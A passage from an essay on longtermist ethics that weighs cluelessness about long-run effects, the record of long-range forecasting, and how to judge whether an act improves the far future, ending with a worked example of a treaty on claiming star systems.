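With *G* at 100 points, the expected value ranges from −10 to 10, so it has no definite sign. The table also shows three variations.

| Chance of helping | Gain 100, loss 100 | The same, plus a sure 1 point | Gain 1,000, loss 1,000 | Gain 130, loss 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −10 | −9 | −100 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 55% | 10 | 11 | 100 | 26.5 |

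A small sure benefit would settle the matter for someone certain that the chance of success is exactly 50%, but not for someone whose range of probabilities includes values on both sides of 50%. Making the act ten times more powerful makes the range of expected values ten times wider, so an act's importance is no evidence that it is good. The sign of the expected value becomes clear if success would gain more than about 1.22 times what failure would lose, because the expected value is then positive even at 45%, the low end of the range. It also becomes clear if better evidence moves the whole range of probabilities to one side of 50%.

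Mogensen combines such ranges with the maximality rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. In the first column, the rule permits both doing the act and not doing it.

Mogensen considers a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saved a young child's life for about $4,500, according to a 2018 estimate. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to fulfil the wish of a seriously ill child. The nets look far better if the donor ignores the risk of human extinction. But Bostrom cautiously estimates that cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A change of one part in 10<sup>16</sup> therefore matters at least as much as one child's life, and nobody can estimate a bed net's effect on the risk of extinction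 that precisely. Mogensen concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets.

He doubts that projects aimed at the far future avoid the problem, since there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. But he admits he can't prove the range of probabilities must be so wide, and relies on the reader's intuition that it is.

Awkwardly, the maximality rule can also let a person pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't, while another loses $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. Yet if a person can't narrow the chance of rain beyond somewhere from 10% to 80%, the rule lets them turn down one bet and then the other. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them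 without understating people's uncertainty.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that Mogensen understates the uncertainty because he leaves out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni turned this worry into an argument about what he calls unawareness. People can't properly weigh the possible outcomes of an act if they can't list them. They have never imagined some outcomes and can describe others only roughly. "AIs with bad values take over", for example, covers worlds of very different value. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the expected value of an act should be a range. In his view the evidence doesn't single out any figure, so the range doesn't represent uncertainty about a correct figure within it.

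DiGiovanni considers two ways around this problem. The first is to trust an intuition that an act's overall effect will be good, even if nobody can say how good. He accepts that such intuitions work in daily life. People can be confident that a sandwich won't kill them because they understand roughly how sandwiches work and have eaten many without harm. But nobody has comparable knowledge of a civilisation run by superintelligent AIs, or any experience of steering one.

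The little experience we have of judging long-run effects seems discouraging. A medieval Christian who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread the faith by force, and probably wouldn't have thought of promoting science. Early warnings about the dangers of AGI looked helpful, but may have encouraged people to found companies to build it. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent might lead them to switch to smaller, less intelligent animals and eat more of them, which could increase total suffering.

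The second solution is to make a rough best guess at the average value of the worlds each description covers. Such guesses need only be slightly better than chance to be useful. DiGiovanni replies that nobody knows whether they are. Intuitions about the far future may be partly accurate, but they may also reflect fashion, self-interest or the plots of novels, and these influences needn't cancel out. An intuition is evidence, but it isn't always strong enough to settle which option is better.

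In the discussion of DiGiovanni's argument, a reader asked him to compare torturing one's family and friends with giving $100 to a charity for shrimp. He agreed that, on his view, nobody can say which would do more for the welfare of everyone across all time, but added that conscience still forbids the torture. Many people will take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong.

The reader's own explanation was that the effects of most acts fade. Even if someone's act causes a lock-in, a similar one would probably have happened a little later, and after a century or so the difference would be negligible. This is a good reason to think that torture is worse than a donation to shrimp. But anyone who calls an act pivotal is claiming that its effect won't fade, so they can't use this explanation for that act. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore a bigger problem for pivotal acts than for ordinary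 good deeds.

His examples show that people have often been wrong about the direction of large effects, but not how often. One could also list judgements that have held up, such as the view that smallpox was worth eradicating. Neither list is a fair sample, so the record supports a wide range of probabilities but doesn't prove that every range must include zero.

### Three replies

Some people reject ranges and insist on a single best estimate. Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" to cluelessness and Mogensen calls it "naive". Greaves allows that it may be correct. Its defenders can point out that skilled forecasters give precise odds on wars and elections, which have too many causes to list, and do much better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that those events depend on fairly familiar human behaviour. When the same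 forecasters estimate the risk from AI, their answers can differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

Using single estimates instead of ranges might not get rid of cluelessness. *Simplifying Cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) sketches an account of cluelessness that doesn't need ranges. A single estimate can also be precise but unstable. If someone puts an act's chance of helping at 51%, and the possible gain and loss are both 100 points, the act's expected value is 2 points. If another afternoon's reading could move the estimate to 49%, it is a poor basis for an irreversible act.

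Greaves's own reply, in a 2020 lecture, was to aim at the long run directly. People could try to reduce the risk of extinction or permanent dystopia, where it is clearer which outcome is better, instead of hoping that bed nets have good distant effects. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, doubts that this avoids the problem. He distinguishes sensitive causes, which have their effect only if countless other details are just right, from insensitive ones, which work under many conditions, as a light switch does. Delaying a stranger is a sensitive cause of whatever the stranger's child later does, and Friederich thinks people can ignore such effects.

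Complex cluelessness typically comes from several insensitive causes, some of which would make the outcome better and others worse. A charity that distributes bed nets can study many of these causes. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked at whether nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Nobody can check a plan to improve the far future against its past results in this way.

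Friederich gives examples of such plans that could backfire. Research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth might make governments less willing to cut emissions. Reducing nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, because the victim would have fewer weapons left to retaliate with. If developers race to build advanced AI before less careful rivals do, the race may lead somebody to build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. Even publicising a neglected danger can give ideas to people who want to do harm.

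These examples show that a good aim doesn't guarantee a good effect, but not that good and bad effects are equally likely. Friederich accepts that focusing on the long run may be justified if the present is an unusually dangerous time or if lock-in is near. He denies only that this focus is a way to avoid cluelessness.

A more cautious reply is to keep options open until people know more. Suppose the world could adopt either of two permanent systems, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 points on average. If waiting would give people a 90% chance of identifying the better system, but also a 20% risk that somebody imposes the worse one in the meantime, then waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 points on average. It is the better choice as long as that risk is below about 44%.

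But the people who learn more may not be the ones who make the choice, and a delay also gives more time to those who want to impose the worse system. DiGiovanni points out that more research is itself a strategy with unknown effects. His objection is weaker where the alternative is irreversible, since a delay usually leaves more mistakes open to correction. Even so, anyone who calls the delay pivotal has to give a reason to expect later generations to choose well.

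### The record of long-range forecasting

Evidence about how far ahead people can predict comes mainly from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than simple rules that extend existing trends. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

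Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cautions that the fall in forecasting accuracy toward chance was smaller than he had expected from hearing the claim. Most of the forecasts that Tetlock called long-term covered only three to five years. Only a few of his ten-year forecasts, and none of his 25-year ones, had come due when he published his results in 2005.

Muehlhauser also looked for studies of other forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, but found that he could learn little from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, somebody predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without saying what would count as one. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were or had much incentive to be accurate, and researchers usually had no simple forecasting method to compare them with. A 2013 study concluded that long-term forecasts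 do worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by how it estimated the accuracy of random guesses.

He also found precise forecasts. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. One success is weak evidence, but population changes slowly, which makes it easier to predict.

A newer study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), analysed forecasts of slow changes made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that predictability tends to decline with time, though faster for some questions than others.

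This gives some hope that expertise can help over 25 years, but a billion years is 40 million times longer. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts for more than a century ahead that would show how accurate people are at that range, so the forecasting record cannot be used to confirm or refute a claim about the billionth year. The record also mostly concerns what will happen, whereas a claim about a pivotal act also depends on the default future, which nobody can observe once the act is done.

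### What the judge has to predict

A pivotal act doesn't require a detailed forecast. Tarsney assumes that people can't predict particular events more than a thousand years ahead, and perhaps know only some general trends. This limited knowledge is enough to compare two lasting states, as he does, just as someone who pushes a ball off a ridge can know which valley it will reach without predicting each bounce.

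Leaving aside how long the two states will last, the judge still has to know which way the act pushes and which state is better. Let *a* be the probability that the act brings about the state it aims for, and suppose that it otherwise backfires and brings about the opposite one. Let *b* be the probability that the intended state is better by 100 points, and suppose that it is otherwise worse by 100. If the two questions are independent, the expected gain over an even chance of either state is

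50(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

If *a* and *b* are both 90%, the gain is 32 points out of a possible 50. If both are 60%, it is only 2. If *a* is 90% but *b* could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the gain could be anywhere from −4 to 4, so its sign is again unknown. Confidence about the direction can't make up for not knowing which state is better, or vice versa.

It is easier to study which state an act pushes the world toward, because the push happens within years or decades and experts can look for ways it might backfire. That evidence can't show which state is better. A lasting world of happy people is clearly better than a lasting world of torture, but few real acts involve such a choice. "Humanity survives" and "democracy lasts" each cover a huge variety of possible worlds, so anyone judging an act has to compare the average value of those worlds with the average value of whatever would exist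 instead.

A vaccine against a plague that could kill everyone would probably make human survival more likely. The doubt is mostly about how good that outcome would be, including how a human future would compare with that of a replacement civilisation. Most people can agree that a world without nuclear war is better, but a particular disarmament treaty might make war more likely. When a laboratory races to build AGI in order to make it safe, people can doubt both whether racing makes AGI safer and whether the resulting future would be good.

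## Deciding what counts as success, and when it can be known

Nobody can wait a billion years to find out whether a pivotal act worked. Funders and governments need an assessment within years, so whoever makes it has to decide what would count as success and which parts of that success could be observed by then.

### Success in fact and success in prospect

An act succeeds in fact if the far future is better because of it. It succeeds in prospect if, given the evidence available at the time, it improved the odds of a better future. Ord likewise separates an act's value in one particular outcome from its value across all possible outcomes.

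If several countries stockpile a vaccine against an engineered plague that nobody ever releases, the stockpile improves the odds of survival but changes nothing about the far future. If a government starts a reckless war that happens to kill the only people who would have built a doomsday weapon, the war succeeds when judged by its actual effects, although every sensible observer expected it to do harm.

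Even someone alive a billion years after the act would know only whether their world was good, not what it would have been like without the act. Suppose the act raised the odds of a good outcome from 40% to 60% and could never make things worse. The outcome would then have been good anyway in 40% of cases, and the act would have made the difference in 20%. An observer who finds a good world should therefore give the act only a one-in-three chance of being responsible. If the act can backfire, the same odds are also consistent with other effects. For example, it might rescue the future in 30% of cases and ruin it in 10%, and the chance that it was responsible for a good world would then be one in two.

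A judge therefore has to assess success before the outcome is known. The judge can reach a verdict at once, but new evidence can overturn it. If researchers later find that a stockpiled vaccine never worked, stockpiling it was still a reasonable choice, but it didn't improve anyone's actual chances.

### Four targets

A judge also needs to know which state of the world the act is supposed to make more likely. People have proposed at least four:

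- **Survival** means getting through the dangers of this century.
- **Existential security** is Ord's term, in *The Precipice*, for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.
- **Viatopia** is MacAskill's word for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.
- **A near-best future** is the final goal.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great one has at least 50%. The percentages come from comparing futures with gambles, so a future has 50% of the value if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

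In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) uses the same scale to define viatopia. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would therefore qualify, while one certain to reach a pleasant future worth 10% of the best would not. For people who don't think value can be quantified this way, he offers another version, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 45% chance of extinction fails this second version. The second version seems closer to what he has in mind, since he lists very low catastrophic risk among viatopia's likely features.

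He compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with their life. A society could likewise acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. It would keep many futures open and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. He prefers this to designing a utopia, because past designs look dreadful now. He also thinks that solving one urgent problem after another would give too little guidance when superintelligence raises many huge problems at once.

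David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with the teenager answers him for some of the list, because peace and knowledge help people with very different goals. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that moral opinions are partly a contest for status. He thought a solution might need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. Viatopia therefore works best as a standard where its features are easy to recognise. A judge can investigate whether the risk of war has fallen, but would have to rely mostly on their own ideas to decide whether better ideas are winning.

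### Survival times flourishing

Longtermists used to treat survival as most of what success required. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) has the impression that they now give more weight to AI risks other than extinction, though she thinks social reasons may explain part of the shift.

MacAskill argues for looking beyond survival with a simple model in which the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the average value of the future if humanity survives. He calls this second factor flourishing. "Surviving" means avoiding any near-worthless future, so a takeover by AIs that create nothing of value counts as a failure even if some humans live on.

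His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, which give an expected value of 8%. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the same odds of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. The last two rows of the table use invented figures for people who are more worried about survival.

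| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 10% | 60% | 54 points | 4 points | 0.07 |

Poor flourishing is a bigger problem than the risk of not surviving whenever the chance of survival, as a percentage, is higher than the value of the future if we survive. On MacAskill's figures, a pivotal act that aimed only at survival and removed every danger this century would add two points on a scale where Yudkowsky's pivotal card adds eighty.

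An act can make survival more likely but the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but whose authoritarian control would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 when civilisation survives without this government, forming it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk greater than 5%.

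The example is aimed at Bostrom's principle that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. Rival governments can also agree that extinction is bad much more easily than they can agree on what a good future contains. But the rule can define success only if nearly all futures are either excellent or almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a good reason to doubt this. Different groups might divide up space, and the future could then be worth anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how much space went to groups that used it well.

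### Why survival may secure so little

The 10% figure needs a defence, since a rich and peaceful future sounds much better than that. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free, on an Earth with restored nature and no war. They argue that even this world could lack most of the value it might have had, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

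A future that seems successful might be too small, because a galaxy of happy people could be billions of times better than one solar system. It might also treat conscious software as property, or its people might misunderstand what makes a life go well. A world devoted to friendship and knowledge wastes most of its resources if only pleasant experience matters, but a world of blissful machines is nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. They also think such failures are normal, since most past societies accepted slavery or the subjection of women, and many present moral outlooks, religious and secular, regard today's world as deeply flawed.

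A single flaw can greatly reduce the value of the future if that value is the product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach even half that.

This result depends almost entirely on multiplying the five scores. If they were averaged instead, about 69% of futures would reach half of the top score. The comparison with a person whose life is going well apart from severe depression makes multiplying plausible for some factors, but nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average product would be 0.17, more than five times what it is when they are independent. MacAskill (2025)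 notes in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that this would favour a single decision-maker, who would tend to get everything right or everything wrong. He says he feels torn about this awkward consequence but still leans towards liberal, decentralised government.

One objection is that value has a ceiling and that a happy Earth already comes close to it. Few people would swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that suffering doesn't seem to have a floor, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If extra happiness adds no value beyond the scale of one solar system, but extra misery keeps making things worse, then anyone who assigns a probability above 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> to misery on the largest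 scale must conclude that human survival is bad on average. This is a strong reason to reject a ceiling without a floor, but it doesn't apply to a view with both, which the paper regards as very implausible.

A narrow target is also less of a problem if people steer towards it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) describes how Moorhouse and MacAskill address this in a later essay. People today agree mostly on things that are useful for many aims, such as health and money, and may disagree much more once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims directly. AI advisers could help people reflect, but people might start from different values or not care about the result. If only some people find the right values, they could trade with the rest, each side giving up what matters less to it. Others could exploit those values by threatening to create things that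 the people who hold them think terrible.

The case for a narrow target seems good, but the 10% figure is a judgement, and someone who prefers 40% isn't making an obvious mistake. With 40% and an 80% chance of survival, perfect flourishing would be worth six times as much as perfect survival, instead of 36 times.

### Objections to the comparison

Seth Herd, responding to MacAskill's summary, thought it far too optimistic to say that survival is near its ceiling. He considered any estimate of disaster below 10% untenable, partly because the people who have studied AI alignment longest tend to be the most worried. Another reader replied that people who find the arguments weak rarely enter the field, so the pattern may come from who stays. MacAskill's 80% chance of survival already allows for a 20% risk, and his conclusion holds under much more pessimistic estimates. At a 50% chance of survival,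 flourishing is still the larger problem by a factor of nine if a future in which we survive is worth 10% of the best possible one.

Another reader objected that getting through one century leaves humanity exposed in the next, so real survival means existential security, which is much harder to achieve. MacAskill answered that later dangers reduce the value of survival and flourishing equally and so don't affect the ratio between them. He is right about the ratio, but a judgment about the billionth year must still account for later dangers, because an act that improves values this century does nothing for that year if humanity dies out first.

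MacAskill also argues that worlds that need saving are probably worse than average, because a well-run world would already have dealt with the danger. If the rescued futures are worth 5% instead of 10%, removing the 20% risk adds one percentage point instead of two. A commenter disagreed, arguing that competition between countries and companies may cause both the danger and much of what makes a society inventive and free.

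The biggest weakness in the case for prioritising flourishing, as MacAskill himself points out, is that a large problem may be impossible to solve, and nobody knows how to raise flourishing from 10% to 100%. On his figures, one extra percentage point of flourishing adds 0.8 points to the value of the future, and one extra point of survival adds 0.1. Work on flourishing is therefore better only if gaining a point of it takes less than eight times the resources needed to gain a point of survival. People know roughly how to make a vaccine, but they know far less about how to make the values of a distant civilisation one point better. For example, giving AI systems legal rights might prevent terrible treatment, but it could also leave humans permanently outvoted.

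### Why delay needs a second step

A delay counts as a success only if somebody has a plan that can be completed in the extra years and leads to a lasting good result. Delay is the easiest kind of success to announce, because anyone can count the years, but a world that meets the same danger six years later, no better prepared, has the same odds as before.

The delay must also be necessary for the plan to work. Suppose a method for making advanced AI safe has a 20% chance of being ready now, a 30% chance of needing up to six more years, and a 50% chance of needing longer. A six-year delay helps only in the second case. If developers would then adopt the method in half of those cases, the delay raises the chance of safe AI by 15 percentage points. Crediting the delay with every future in which AI turns out to be safe would overstate its effect.

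MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a short delay could lead to the longer one that is needed. The country that leads in AI could pause its most advanced work for a month without losing its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and then several more. They would make each decision with fresh information and better AI advice, and wouldn't have to agree at the start to a pause lasting decades. Similarly, a one-month convention could write a temporary constitution for the world and set a date to renegotiate it.

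He also fears this dynamic in dictators, who can use a short hold on power to secure a longer one. A commenter pointed out that a dictator wants to stay in power throughout, whereas the people who extend a pause have to keep changing their minds in favour of more pausing. Another commenter worried that advertising the plan would put off anyone willing to accept a pause of one month but not ten years.

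A pause that is meant to grow needs longer extensions as well as goodwill. If it starts at one month and each extension is twice as long as the last, six extensions take it past ten years. With a 90% chance of agreement each time, it has a 53% chance of lasting that long. If the leaders instead have to agree every month, they need 119 extensions, and even a 99% chance of agreement each time gives only a 30% chance of reaching ten years.

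### How long counts as lasting

Ord suggests calling a change to humanity's trajectory "lasting" if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future. He accepts that any exact cut-off is arbitrary. The required duration depends on how long that future is, so a change could meet his standard but fail the billion-year test, or the reverse.

If humanity lasts a million years, a reform that survives for 100,000 counts as lasting in Ord's sense, even though it has no effect in the billionth year. If humanity lasts for 10<sup>13</sup> years, until the smallest stars burn out, a change has to persist for a trillion years to count. A change that lasted two billion years would then meet the definition of a pivotal act but not Ord's standard. His measure is useful for estimating what share of the future an act improves. The fixed date is better for applying the original definition, and it doesn't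 require a guess about when humanity will end.

### Locking in a good result or keeping it correctable

People can't correct a permanent mistake, which is a problem when an effect that has to last a billion years seems to call for something permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that new global laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a set amount of computing. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, a more recent precedent, was the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating the final ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States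 to join.

Temporary rules suit questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as which rights AIs should have. They can't make a result last a billion years by themselves. A law that expires every 20 years would need 50 million renewals, and to have a 50% chance of being renewed every time, its risk of failure at each renewal would have to be about one in 70 million.

A society's ability to notice and fix its mistakes could last instead. Suppose such a society slips into a bad state once every 1,000 years on average and takes 100 years to recover. Over the long run, it spends 91% of its time in the good state, whichever state it started in. That is 21 percentage points better than locking in a system that has a 70% chance of being good, provided both arrangements last.

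But the correctable society can also lose its ability to correct itself, for example if a dictator takes over for good. If that happened once in a million years on average, the ability would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years. To beat a perfectly secure fixed system with a 70% chance of being good, the correctable society needs at least a 77% chance of keeping that ability for a billion years, so such takeovers must happen less than once every 3.8 billion years on average. If the fixed system could fail at the same rate, the correctable society would have the better chance of success.

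A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live. Even that society would need one permanent rule, that nobody may close the question. It seems sensible to lock in as little as possible beyond protection against extinction and permanent tyranny. Anyone who proposes to lock in more should show that later people couldn't improve on it, or that waiting would let somebody lock in something worse.

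### Signs that people can check within decades

Judges can watch for earlier signs that an act is working. Each has its own unit and its own way of misleading.

| Sign | Unit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters become less worried | Percentage points of existential risk | Nobody can check their accuracy, and the question may have changed |
| A dangerous technology arrives later | Years of delay | Nobody may have a plan for using the time |
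| A treaty stays in force | Years, or number of renewals | It may not have faced a serious test, and bad treaties last too |
| Inspectors can track the chips that train AI | Share of the world's computing power | Better software can make AI more capable without more chips |
| No country or company dominates | Shares of wealth, computing or military power | The balance may be temporary, and rivals may race |
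| People are richer and healthier | Income, years of healthy life | Others might have achieved this soon anyway, and it may be a tiny part of what is possible |
| Experts expect a better future | Percentage of achievable value | Nobody knows what the best feasible future is |

Percentage points of existential risk are the most popular unit and come closest to what a judge wants to know, but estimates of that risk don't all measure the same thing. MacAskill cites estimates for this century of 1% from superforecasters, 4% from Metaculus and 16% from Ord. The first two cover extinction, while Ord's covers every existential catastrophe, so an apparent fall from 16% to 4% could come entirely from switching definitions.

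Good forecasting records don't solve this. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, quoted in the discussion of MacAskill's summary, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until the catastrophe happens, someone who always predicts that it won't will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. In two-thirds of cases, it doesn't happen for at least 20 years.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a broader unit, the grand challenge, which is an event where the decisions around it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. This unit includes improvements unrelated to catastrophe. It is also harder to measure, because it requires estimating how good the future will be as well as whether there will be one.

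None of these signs is strong evidence of how long an effect will last. If nullifying events occur at a rate of 1% per year, a century has a 37% chance of passing without one, so a century without one counts against a rate that high. At rates of 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> per year, the chances are 99.99% and 99.99999%. A judge therefore can't use a century of success to distinguish between these two rates, though after a billion years the effect would almost certainly be gone at the first and would have a 37% chance of surviving at the second. Learning a rate from observation takes roughly the typical time between events. Until then, the judge has to rely on arguments about what could hold the result in place.

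### A full assessment

Suppose several governments propose a treaty that bars anyone from claiming other star systems until most countries have agreed on how to share them. The good outcome is that countries divide the star systems by agreement, and the alternative is that whoever arrives first takes them all.

The judge first estimates the chance of a fair agreement. Without the treaty, it is 40%, which has to account for the possibility that other governments would propose a similar treaty in time. With the treaty, it is 60%, which has to allow for backfiring, for example if the negotiations prompt somebody to launch early. The act therefore raises the chance by 20 percentage points.

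The judge expects a future divided by agreement to achieve 70% of achievable value on average, and a future decided by a race to achieve 20%, so the value at stake is half of achievable value. These two averages should already account for any doubt about whether the agreed future would be better.

Finally, the judge sets the nullification rate, *r*, at 10<sup>−9</sup> per year, which leaves 37% of the effect after a billion years. The expected gain in the billionth year is

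0.20 × 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.037,

or 3.7% of the value achievable at that date. If *r* is 10<sup>−8</sup>, only 0.005% of the effect is left, and the gain falls to about 0.0005%. If the judge finds both rates equally likely, the expected gain is about 1.8%.

Such a calculation can easily count replacement twice. The arrival of aliens or another species that would make the treaty irrelevant is a nullifying event, so *r* already includes it. A judge who then multiplied 3.7% by a 25% chance that nobody replaces humanity would get 0.9%, a quarter of the correct figure. The judge could instead leave replacements out of *r* and account for them in the value at stake, which works better if they would be only partly as good as humans.

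Whether 3.7% makes the treaty pivotal depends on the standard used. It is more than Yudkowsky's one-point card adds and far less than his eighty-point card adds. It is 37 times the threshold for a grand challenge, though that threshold applies to the whole future rather than to one date. At the higher rate, the treaty falls far short of all these standards, even though it improves the odds today by the same amount.

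Fifty years later, people may know whether countries reached an agreement. If they did, and the treaty could only have helped, there is a one-in-three chance that they would not have agreed without it, and its expected gain in the billionth year rises to 6.1%. If they didn't, the gain is zero. The 37% will be as doubtful then as it is now, because fifty quiet years are almost equally likely at either rate.
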